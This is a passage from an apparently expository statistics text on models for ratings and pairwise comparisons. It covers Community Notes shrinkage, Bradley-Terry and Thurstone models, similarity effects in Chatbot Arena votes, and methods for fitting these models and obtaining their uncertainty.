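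Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that these penalties are equivalent to normal priors centred on zero. With the other values held fixed, we get a note's intercept by subtracting μ, leniency and taste from each of its ratings, adding up the results and dividing by n + λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is our shrinkage formula with a prior mean of 0 and λ imaginary ratings.

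According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the current core algorithm requires a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note that passes first goes through a short preview period, and its status can change until two weeks after it was created.

Because of the shrinkage, whether a note passes the limit of 0.40 also depends on how many ratings it has. After k ratings, its adjusted average has to reach 0.40 × (1 + λ/k), where λ is the number of ratings the penalty is equivalent to. λ depends on how the software scales the errors, but if it were 5, a note with an adjusted average of 0.6 would need 10 ratings and a note with 0.5 would need 20. *Needs More Ratings* calls the intercept penalty the main barrier to publication. It examines 529,847 notes that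 met every core condition except the intercept limit, and about a third of them seem to have had an adjusted average above 0.40 but too few ratings.

This caution delays good notes and doesn't guarantee that published ones keep their helpful status. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 later lost it. After a note appeared, people with views similar to the author's gave it more positive ratings and people with opposing views gave it more negative ones. Publication changes who rates a note and how, but the model treats early and late ratings as if they came from the same process.

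The prior also starts new raters' factors near zero, so the algorithm treats them as people with neutral views. Goyal and colleagues warn that ratings from neutral people have the most influence on a note's intercept, which helps anyone who wants to manipulate the result. The algorithm also gives careful and careless raters the same weight once it has accounted for their views. Goyal and colleagues therefore multiply the note's quality by a separate number for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow quality. The number is near zero for someone who clicks at random.

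In tests on 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on notes with many ratings. Since no one knows the true quality of these notes, they judged accuracy by how close early estimates came to later ones. Early and later estimates can agree and both be wrong if most raters make the same mistake.

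### Learning a person's taste from ten ratings

Community Notes estimates taste to remove it, but a photo app that sorts pictures for one user needs to predict that user's taste, perhaps from only ten ratings. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) uses other people's ratings to learn how tastes usually differ, then uses the ten ratings to infer which of these differences apply to the new user.

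They first describe each picture with 390 numbers, which they take from AI models that can process images. Six of these models rate the picture, and the numbers include the ratings they expect to give and summaries of their internal states. A person's predicted rating is a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, and the weights, w, represent the person's taste. Jadhav and colleagues estimate such weights for 219 other raters. The average of these weights, μ, represents the typical taste, and their covariance matrix, Σ, shows in which ways people tend to differ from it. If X contains the numbers for the pictures the new user has rated, y the user's ratings and σ² the noise variance, the estimate is

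ŵ = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²).

If we replace the 390 numbers and the constant with a single 1 for every picture, this becomes the shrinkage formula for a mean. With no ratings, the estimate is the typical taste. Each rating moves it, mostly in directions in which other people's tastes vary. For example, if people often disagree about black-and-white photographs, a few ratings of such photographs can change the predictions for every black-and-white photograph.

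The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings of pictures that the method had not used for that person, with 200 people in each dataset:

| Information used | Photographs, 10 ratings | Photographs, 100 ratings | Artworks, 10 ratings | Artworks, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's ratings only | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| The person's own ratings only | 0.325 | 0.606 | 0.265 | 0.554 |
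| Both | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.532 | 0.627 |

For photographs, ten personal ratings barely improve predictions based on other people's ratings. They help much more with artworks, where tastes differ more. Even for photographs, 100 ratings raise the correlation from 0.457 to 0.524 for the 50 people who agree least with the crowd. Without a prior, ten ratings give poor predictions in both datasets.

The best earlier result on the same photograph test was 0.581 with ten ratings. In a different test on the same photographs, however, neural networks trained on that collection reached correlations of about 0.71, against 0.66 for the new method. Their advantage probably depends on training for that kind of picture, since one such network reached only 0.206 on artworks. The new method also needs suitable raters to learn from. When Jadhav and colleagues used the prior from photographs to predict ratings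 of artworks, the correlation with ten ratings fell from 0.532 to 0.430. They expect the method to work worst for people whose taste is unlike any earlier rater's, because the prior pulls the predictions for these people towards the majority's taste.

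## Comparisons of two items

An item's share of wins depends partly on how strong its opponents were. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by using the difference between two items' scores to calculate the odds that one beats the other. It estimates a single score for each item from the raters' choices.

### From impressions to odds

In Thurstone's account, a person comparing two handwriting samples picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. We can write the impression of item i as sᵢ + ε, where sᵢ is the item's score and ε is random noise, drawn again for each item in each comparison.

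We get the Bradley-Terry model if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give this derivation, among many others, in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If we write πᵢ for exp(sᵢ), the impression of item i is below x with probability exp(−πᵢe⁻ˣ). A wins when B's impression is below A's, so we multiply the density of A's impression at x by the probability that B's is lower, and integrate over all x:

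P(A beats B) = ∫ π_A e⁻ˣ exp(−(π_A + π_B)e⁻ˣ) dx = π_A/(π_A + π_B).

This equals σ(s_A − s_B), where σ is again the logistic function, so the log-odds of a win for A are s_A − s_B. An item that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88% of the time.

Thurstone assumed normal noise instead. If each impression has a standard deviation of τ, the probability becomes Φ((s_A − s_B)/(τ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological argument from 1967 for each choice of noise. If an impression is the average of many small sensations, its noise will be roughly normal, but if it is the strongest of them, the noise will often be close to a Gumbel distribution. They add that the two models usually fit data very similarly. The models differ mainly when one item is strongly favoured over the other. If A beats B 90% of the time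 and B beats C 90% of the time, C should beat A about once in 82 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and about once in 190 under Thurstone's.

To estimate the scores, let wᵢⱼ be the number of times item i beat item j. The log-likelihood is

Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where the sum includes each pair in both orders. At its maximum, the number of wins the model expects for each item, given the opponents it met, equals the number it actually had. For example, suppose X won 8 of 10 comparisons with an item whose score is −1, and Y won 5 of 10 with an item whose score is 1. X's score is then −1 + ln(8/2) = 0.39 and Y's is 1, so Y ranks higher although it won less often.

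### Two items that never met

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 6 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 7/3 for A over B and 6/4 for B over C. Log-odds add in the Bradley–Terry model, so odds multiply. The odds for A over C are therefore 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5, a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. Thurstone's model also gives 0.78.

The variance of log-odds estimated from w wins and l losses is roughly 1/w + 1/l. For the two links together it is

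1/7 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 0.89,

so the standard error is 0.94. The approximate 95% interval for the log-odds runs from −0.60 to 3.11, and the interval for the probability from 0.35 to 0.96. Twenty comparisons therefore do not establish that A is better than C. If raters had compared A and C directly 20 times and A had won about the same share, the interval would run from 0.55 to 0.91.

Even the wider interval takes for granted that odds multiply along the chain. These data can't test that assumption, because A never met C.

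The results also determine only the differences between the scores. If we set B's score to 0, A's is 0.85 and C's is −0.41, but adding 100 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. Analysts usually fix the zero point by making the scores average zero, which gives A 0.70, B −0.15 and C −0.55. As with raters and essays, the comparisons must link all the items into one network.

### An item that never loses

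If A wins all five of its comparisons with B, the likelihood of a score difference d is σ(d)⁵. This is 0.21 when d is 1, 0.78 when d is 3 and 0.9998 when d is 10. The likelihood keeps rising with d, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of A's lead is infinite. The same happens when a group of items never loses to the rest. Ford showed in 1957 that all estimates are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

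A prior solves this problem. If we assume before seeing the votes that d is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difference after five wins out of five is 1.18, which means A would beat B 76% of the time. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the figures are 2.13 and 89%. After 50 wins out of 50, the two priors lead to win rates of 94% and 98%, so the choice between them matters much less. Many programs instead subtract a penalty for large scores from the log-likelihood, which works like a prior, as it does in Community Notes.

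### Ties and rankings

Davidson extended the model to ties in 1970. With d for the score difference again, the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportions

e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2),

where ν describes how readily raters call a tie. If ν is 1, equally good items tie a third of the time. When A leads by 2, it wins 67% of the time, ties 24% and loses 9%. An older model by Rao and Kupper treats a tie as a difference too small for the rater to notice.

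In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are still e^d, so using the same ν for all pairs doesn't distort the scores. However, counting each tie as half a win does distort them. In the example, A would get 79% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 1.31 instead of 2.

However, a single ν may not be enough. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) applied both tie models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems. They report errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. When they let each system contribute its own tendency to tie, the errors became about a hundred times smaller. Some of this improvement is expected because they added many parameters and measured the fit on the same votes used to estimate them.

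Raters may also put three or more items in order. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item is its π divided by the sum of the π values for all the items still available. In the earlier example, the values of π for A, B and C are in the ratio 3.5 : 1.5 : 1. The rater puts A first with probability 3.5/6 and then prefers B to C with probability 1.5/2.5, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.35.

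A ranking of four items involves three successive choices of the best remaining item but implies six pairwise results. If we enter those six results into the Bradley-Terry model as independent comparisons, we will usually be too confident in the scores.

The model assumes that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available (Luce's choice axiom). A is 3.5 times as likely as C to come first, whether or not B is on the list.

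### Covariates and groups of raters

We can add terms to the log-odds for other influences on a choice, such as the advantage of coming first in a pair, which we estimated earlier by showing both orders. If we add a term for the difference in length between two answers, we can estimate how much raters favour longer answers and compare AI systems as if their answers had been equally long.

This works because a system's answers vary in length. If an item always has the same length, its score can absorb any effect of length, and we can't estimate the two separately. We can avoid this problem by removing the separate scores and predicting each item's quality only from a weighted sum of its features. The software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* allows this. The model can then predict results for items that nobody has compared. Reward models do the same with a neural network instead of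 a weighted sum.

If groups of raters have different preferences, we can give each group its own set of scores. In a mixture model, the probability that A beats B is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose three groups of equal size have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and each group gives its first, second and third items scores of 2, 0 and −2. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 59% of votes. A single Bradley-Terry model for all raters would give the three items the same score, although nobody thinks they are equally good.

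Groups of raters who score items differently are hard to recover if we know only how the votes split on each pair. With two groups and four items, we have six vote shares but seven unknowns: three score differences in each group and the groups' relative size. With five items, we have ten shares and nine unknowns. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that two groups are then identifiable except in special cases, provided raters compare every pair. Knowing which votes came from the same person also helps, because people in the same group tend to make the same combinations of choices.

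### One score for all opponents

A Bradley-Terry model for 129 AI systems has 128 free parameters, from which it predicts the results of 8,256 different pairs. It needs so few because it makes a strong assumption about how results fit together, stronger than either weak or strong stochastic transitivity. In the example, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the higher of the two known rates. The Bradley-Terry model allows only one rate, about 78%.

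Cycles violate even the weakest of these conditions. The three groups of raters above produce a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent, but a single person can also produce one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered students five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents and by a small change in probability, and the students saw each probability only as a sector on a disc. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the payoff, but to notice the difference in probability when the gambles were far apart.

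Eight students compared each pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the gamble with the larger payoff in 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles. If we multiply the corresponding odds along the chain, that student should have preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 one more than 99% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students showed cycles, which were statistically significant for five of them.

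Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles and chose these eight students from a group of 18 because they showed signs of the pattern in a first session. He notes that several earlier experiments had found no significant violations. His results show that stable cycles exist, but not how common they are in ordinary ratings.

### Near-copies

A different problem arises when some items closely resemble each other. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960 as an objection to Luce's axiom. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with buses and a train. Suppose a traveller doesn't care about the colour of a bus, and chooses the bus 60% of the time when offered any one bus and the train. Offered three buses of different colours and the train, she might still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Luce's axiom would require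 the train's share to fall to 2/11, or about 18%. The buses take choices mainly from each other, a pattern Tversky later called the similarity effect.

Near-copies can also lead to wrong predictions when there are only two options. Suppose two buses are identical except that one costs a euro less. A euro hardly matters to someone choosing between a bus and a train, so each bus might win about half its comparisons with the train. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict that people choosing between the two buses would take each about half the time, but almost everyone would take the cheaper one.

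Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose measuring how easy two options are to compare by dividing the overall difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. In one of their examples, someone who uses 10 gigabytes a month compares other phone plans with one that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte saves $9.95. The monthly fees differ by $0.05 and the data charges by $10, so the ratio is 0.99. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte saves $7.45, but the monthly fees differ by $21.05 and the data charges by $28.50, so the ratio is only 0.15. In experiments where the researchers had fixed the value of each option, people made more than four times as many errors at the lowest ratios as at the highest.

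Thurstone's original formula allows for this effect by including a correlation r between the noise in the two impressions. With equal standard deviations τ, the score difference is divided by τ√(2(1 − r)). If two items share most of what makes an impression vary, r is high, the shared noise cancels out, and even a small difference in scores decides most comparisons. But a separate correlation for every pair would always leave more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone assumed the same correlation for all pairs.

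### A test on 1.8 million votes

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, got round this problem by sorting pairs of AI systems into a few kinds before looking at the votes. A pair could be two versions of one model, two sizes from the same generation, two other models from the same developer, or unrelated. They then estimated one multiplier k for each kind of related pair:

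log-odds of i over j = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ).

For unrelated pairs, k is 1, as in the ordinary model. A k above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. The data were about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. The main analysis left out ties and pairs with fewer than 50 other votes.

| Analysis | Two versions | Two sizes | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
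| Main analysis (95% interval) | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) |
| Ties included, Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer votes from 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

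A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting scores to all the votes. For each pair, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with those implied by results against shared opponents. For unrelated pairs, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied ones, so multiplying odds worked well for these pairs. The ratio was 1.28 for two versions of the same model, 1.23 for two sizes of the same model and 1.10 for models from the same developer.

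The multipliers stayed above 1 in all the checks in the table, but the one for versions depends on how we treat ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models, so counting ties as half wins pulls the results for versions closer to even. The estimate for versions also uses only 17 pairs.

The 2025 votes, a separate collection of about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models, give weaker evidence for the same pattern. Taken together, their three multipliers differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). But when only pairs with at least 50 votes were included, as in the main analysis, the interval for each multiplier reached or nearly reached 1.

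The reason the votes are more one-sided is less clear. Voters may compare near-copies on the few details that differ, as the theory suggests. Voters' tastes may also differ. If some like a developer's style and others dislike it, those preferences pull its models' results against other developers' models towards 50%, but they cancel out when voters compare two of its own models. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate these explanations with Arena's data.

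Arena's votes can't test Luce's axiom directly either, because voters see only two answers. Four AI judges were therefore asked to choose between three. When an unrelated third answer was replaced with one from a near-copy of the first answer's model, the odds of the judges choosing the second answer over the first rose by about 11%, as the bus example would predict. Within a single prompt, the rise was only about 3%, and the uncertainty interval included zero. Part of the overall rise may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

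Correcting the scores for these effects hardly changed Arena's ranking. On the 2024 votes, the rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.9999, and no two closely related models changed places. The largest change in a score was 8 points on the Elo scale, where an 8-point lead means winning 51% of the time. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

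The ranking can therefore be accurate even when the predicted result of a particular match is not. Developers often care most about the match between a new version and the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes measured the new version's win rate against the old one to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes on matches with other models were still off by 2.5 points, no matter how many votes the researchers added.

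## Fitting the model and obtaining its uncertainty

Fitting a model means estimating its unknown quantities from the ratings. Some methods give only the best value of each quantity, while others also show which other values are plausible. The methods largely agree when there are hundreds of ratings per rater and item, but when there are only three, the choice of method can determine the result.

### Three right answers out of three

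Suppose a new rater has labelled three items with known answers and got all three right. The maximum likelihood estimate of her accuracy is 1.00, the value that makes this record most probable. Since the vote of a rater with accuracy p has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), her vote has infinite weight. If she answers "yes" to the next item and five colleagues who are each right 80% of the time answer "no", the model gives "yes" a probability of 1.

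A Beta(4, 2) prior has the same effect as adding four right answers and two wrong ones to her record. The posterior is Beta(7, 2), with a mean of 7/9, or about 0.78. Her "yes" then multiplies the odds of "yes" by 3.5, and each colleague's "no" divides them by 4. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the correct answer is "yes" is 0.3% instead of 100%.

This mistake is harder to notice when we don't know any answers. In the Dawid-Skene model, the EM algorithm can also estimate an accuracy of 1.00 for someone who gave few labels. It then treats all of that person's labels as true, which seems to confirm the perfect accuracy. Pullin and colleagues made Bayesian fitting the default in their R package, rater, partly because EM often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1.

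Maximum likelihood is cheap, however. In the Bradley-Terry model, we can repeat Zermelo's update until the values settle:

πᵢ ← (wins of item i) / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between items i and j. Fang and colleagues describe a rearrangement from 2023 that usually converges much faster, though it can fail if we update all the items at once. The Bradley-Terry likelihood has only one peak. The Dawid-Skene likelihood can have several, and EM may stop at a lower one, so it is worth running it from different starting values.

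### Intervals around a single best value

If the log-likelihood falls steeply on both sides of its peak, only values near the peak fit the ratings well. The standard error is roughly 1/√c, where c is the curvature at the peak (the second derivative with its sign reversed). For a rater who gets a share p of n answers right, this gives √(p(1 − p)/n). We also used this method to calculate our interval for A against C, which raters had never compared directly.

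The bootstrap imitates repeating the study. We draw ratings at random from our data, putting each one back before the next draw, until we have as many as before. We then refit the model, repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the estimates. The table compares both methods with the posterior under the Beta(4, 2) prior:

| Method | 3 right out of 3 | 270 right out of 300 |
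|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, interval from curvature | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) |
| Maximum likelihood, interval from bootstrap | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) |
| Peak of the posterior, interval from curvature | 0.86 (0.60–1.12) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Mean and interval of the whole posterior | 0.78 (0.47–0.97) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |

With three answers, all of them right, the first two methods give an uncertainty of zero. The bootstrap does so because resampling three right answers never produces a wrong one. Adding the prior and using only the peak of the posterior gives a more sensible estimate, but the interval includes accuracies above 1, which are impossible.

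For large Bradley-Terry models, Fang and colleagues review proofs that curvature gives valid intervals even as the number of items grows. For this to hold, the comparisons must connect the items well, and no item can have far fewer comparisons than the others. An interval for an item's score doesn't directly give an interval for its rank, because the rank also depends on the other items' scores. Researchers have developed versions of the bootstrap for ranks.

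### What to resample

Drawing single ratings treats them all as independent. If a strict rater gave 120 of them, they share her severity, and we can account for this only by drawing whole raters with all their ratings. In the budget example, 200 answers had three ratings each, and the variances were 0.25 for quality, 1 for noise and 0.09 for severity. On average, the bootstrap would give roughly these standard errors for the mean score:

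| What we resample | 5 raters | 60 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Answers, each with all its ratings | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Raters, each with all their ratings | 0.126 | 0.059 |
| Correct value for new answers and new raters | 0.145 | 0.066 |

With five raters, resampling single ratings gives an interval only a third as wide as it should be. Resampling raters gives an interval much closer to the right width but still too narrow, partly because five people are too few to show how much raters differ. Resampling both raters and answers covers both sources of variation, but it counts the noise in single ratings about three times. With 60 raters, it would give a standard error of about 0.09, which is too large.

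We should resample whatever would be different if we repeated the study. If a company always uses the same five reviewers and wants to know how they would score further answers, 0.055 is about right. If it wants to know what reviewers in general would think, it has to resample reviewers, and should hire more of them.

### Drawing from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces thousands of complete sets of parameter values, called draws, which occur in proportion to their posterior probability. In its simplest form, it starts from one set and proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change to a more probable set. If the new set is less probable, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new set's posterior density divided by the current set's. We can then answer most questions by counting draws. If item X has a higher score than item Y in 720 of 1,000 draws,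 the probability that X is better is 72%. We can count ranks in the same way, because each draw puts all the items in order.

Sampling with small random steps is slow when a model has thousands of unknowns. Stan, a programming language for statistical models, uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the log posterior to make long moves that still end at plausible values. But a true label is either "yes" or "no", so there is no slope to follow. We therefore remove the labels from the model by summing over their possible values.

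Take the earlier item that a rater with an accuracy of 90% called yes and two with 60% called no. If a draw contains these accuracies, the labels have a probability of 0.144 if the answer is yes and 0.036 if it is no. Both answers are equally common, so the item's contribution to the likelihood is

0.5 × 0.144 + 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09.

The sampler needs only this sum. Afterwards, we can use its two parts to recover the probability of each label. In this draw, the probability of "yes" is 0.072/0.09, or 80%. If another draw has accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the parts are 0.048 and 0.042, and the probability is 53%. Averaging these probabilities over all draws gives the posterior probability of "yes", which includes our uncertainty about the raters.

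The sums stay manageable because the items are independent given the error rates. For Dawid and Skene's 45 patients and four classes, we need 180 terms instead of one for each of the about 10²⁷ possible combinations of classes. According to the *Latent Discrete Parameters* chapter of Stan's user guide, this version converges quickly, unlike one that draws a value for every label in turn. With flat priors, maximizing the same function gives Dawid and Skene's EM estimates.

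The rater package does all this with a single command. In Pullin and colleagues' fit, anaesthetist A recognised class 1 patients 86% of the time, with a 90% interval from 79% to 93%. Patient 3 had a 60% probability of belonging to class 2 and a 40% probability of class 1. The package can also search for the peak of the posterior, but the resulting probabilities were closer to 0 and 1 because this method treats the error rates at the peak as exact. With five or more classes, the search can also fail because the default prior then adds less than one imaginary rating for each wrong label, which makes its density infinite at an error rate of 0.

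### Chains that disagree about the labels

In the earlier table of 20 items, the labels fitted two opposite versions equally well, with rater A right either 95% or 5% of the time. Suppose we run four chains, which are separate MCMC runs, and two settle on each version. Averaging their draws gives A an accuracy of 50% and every item a 50% probability of "yes", regardless of the ratings. This problem is called label switching. Stan's *Label switching in mixture models* explains that a chain usually gets stuck near one peak of the posterior, and that only results that don't depend on the names of the classes remain valid. For example, we could still predict how often A and B will agree.

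As with EM, one remedy is to start the chains near the sensible version. Carpenter's code in *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation* starts with every rater giving the right label 80% of the time. This works if the chains stay there.

Another remedy is to constrain the model. Han and colleagues require each rater to be more likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes than when it is no. This rules out the reversed version, but the model then can't describe someone who confused the two buttons, so they advise against the constraint if the data include such raters. Constraints can also hide uncertainty. If we tell two classes apart by requiring the first to be rarer, no draw will show it as the more common one, even if the ratings leave it unclear which class is rarer.

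To check convergence, we run several chains from different starting values and compute R̂, which compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 when the chains agree, and a common rule is to accept values below 1.01. Han and colleagues ran four chains for each model, discarded the first 1,000 draws of each and kept the next 1,000, and every R̂ was below 1.01. Successive draws often resemble each other, so we should also check the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would contain as much information. If 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of 400, the sampling error of a posterior mean is 1/√400, or 5%, of the posterior standard deviation.

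A good R̂ value doesn't prove that the ratings determine a quantity. Stan's *Problematic Posteriors* gives an example in which the mean of 100 numbers is the sum of two unknowns. The numbers determine only the sum, just as ratings from separate groups of essays and markers couldn't separate quality from severity. Without priors, R̂ was 5.2 for each unknown. Weak priors brought it down to 1.0, but the 90% interval for the first unknown still ran from −12 to 12. It therefore helps to compare each posterior with its prior to see how much the ratings have reduced the uncertainty.

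Chains that all start in the same place may also agree because none of them has reached another peak of the posterior distribution. A further test is to simulate ratings with known error rates and check whether the program recovers those rates, as Carpenter's code does with 500 items and five raters. Neither this test nor running longer chains will show whether real raters tend to make the same mistakes.

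### Why variational intervals are often too narrow

Variational inference searches a chosen family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior, instead of sampling from the posterior. This can be much faster than MCMC, but the common mean-field version assumes that the unknowns, or groups of them, are independent.

Suppose the quality of an essay and the severity of its marker each have a posterior standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation arises because the mark mainly determines quality minus severity, so a stricter marker implies a better essay. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalises giving probability to combinations that the posterior almost rules out, such as a bad essay and a strict marker. A distribution that treats quality and severity as independent must be narrow to give these combinations little probability. If the posterior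 is normal, the variance of the quality shrinks to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true quality only 46% of the time.

The same approximation overstates the uncertainty in the expected mark, which is quality minus severity. The posterior variance of this difference is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, but the approximation gives 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, where the approximation gives too little variance on average but too much in the direction in which the data vary most. A model's uncertainty can therefore seem wide enough when it predicts new ratings and still be too narrow for items and raters.

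More data doesn't necessarily correct the mean-field approximation. *Bend to Mend* (2025) cites a proof that it still leaves out correlations in very large samples. In simulations with ordinal data, *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) found that mean-field intervals contained the true values too rarely even when samples were large. Two better approximations came close to the intended coverage rate and took a small fraction of the time MCMC needed.

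In *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023) study models with separate effects for many members of two or more groups, such as raters and items. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the mean-field variance falls further below the correct variance as observations and parameters increase. They avoid this by letting some effects depend on others in the approximation, and the computation still grows only in proportion to the data. They also show that, for normal posteriors, the usual algorithm converges slowly when the approximation is poor, so slow convergence is a warning sign.

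### Updating as ratings arrive

A website that collects comparisons all day may want new scores after every vote. The Elo system, known from chess, changes a rating by

K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often a number such as 32. This is one small step towards the maximum of the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Elo gives no measure of uncertainty, and the order of the results matters. If two equal players each win once, the one who won first ends up about 3 points behind the other.

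Glicko and TrueSkill store a standard deviation along with each rating. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) derives Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill within one framework, in which Glicko uses the Bradley-Terry model and TrueSkill uses Thurstone's. In a simple version, A and B have variances v_A and v_B that add up to V, and A has a predicted chance p of winning. If A wins, its score rises by

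v_A(1 − p)/(1 + Vp(1 − p)).

Suppose A and B both have a score of 0, but A is new, with a variance of 1, and B is well known, with a variance of 0.01. If A beats B, A's score rises by 0.40 and B's falls by 0.004. A's standard deviation also falls, from 1 to 0.89, so its next result will change its score less.

Because players can improve or decline, the variance grows again between matches. In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) distinguish filtering, which estimates current skill from the results so far, from smoothing, which also uses later results to revise past estimates. To limit computation, nearly all such methods treat the players' skills as independent after each update, which discards the correlations between them, as mean-field inference does.

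Particle filters represent each skill by many guesses instead of a mean and a standard deviation. They give more weight to the guesses that predicted the latest result well, and periodically replace unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones. Particle filters can describe lopsided distributions, but they take more computation, and their estimates are erratic if there are too few guesses. *BayesJudge* uses a particle filter.

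### Choosing a method

MCMC is a good default for a finished study with up to several thousand items. Han and colleagues used it for about 4,000 X-rays with five raters each and for about 3,000 sentence pairs with nearly 200 raters. Using MCMC matters most when many raters or items have only a few ratings, or when someone will act on the probabilities, for example by sending doubtful cases to an expert.

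If every rater and item has hundreds of ratings and we need only labels or a ranking, we can find the peak of the posterior, since the remaining uncertainty about the raters hardly changes the result. Pullin and colleagues also suggest this for very large datasets and for fitting many models. We should keep the prior even then, because a large dataset can still contain raters with three labels. The curvature of the log posterior at its peak gives quick intervals for well-measured quantities. If raters' habits may affect the result in ways the model leaves out, a bootstrap over raters is safer, provided there are dozens of raters.

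When MCMC is too slow but we need the whole posterior, a variational method that keeps the main correlations is better than a mean-field one. We can test the approximation by running MCMC on part of the data and comparing the intervals. Online updates make sense when scores have to be current or the items change. If the items stay the same, periodically refitting the model to all the comparisons removes the effect of the order in which they arrived.

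## Checking the model and comparing it with plain averaging

Agreement between chains shows that the sampling program has worked, but not that the model describes the ratings well. Four further checks test whether the model recovers known values, predicts hidden ratings, generates data that resemble the real ratings, and gives probabilities that match observed frequencies. Even a model that does well on all four may produce the same labels as a majority vote, so we also need to know when a model is worth the extra work.

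### Recovering known values

The first check, used in Carpenter's code, is to simulate ratings from known values and see whether the model recovers those values. The simulated data should have the same pattern of who rated what as the real data. If the model can't recover the values when all its assumptions are true, it won't do so with real ratings. Repeating the simulation also tests the model's intervals. In 100 simulated datasets, a 95% interval should contain the true value about 95 times, and anything from 91 to 99 is compatible with that.

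When ratings are sparse, this check often shows that we can't tell good raters from bad ones. Suppose the raters' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each rater labels ten items, the share they get right correlates only 0.63 with their true accuracy, even if we know all the answers. With 100 items each, the correlation is 0.93. A project with ten labels per rater should not dismiss anyone based on these estimates.

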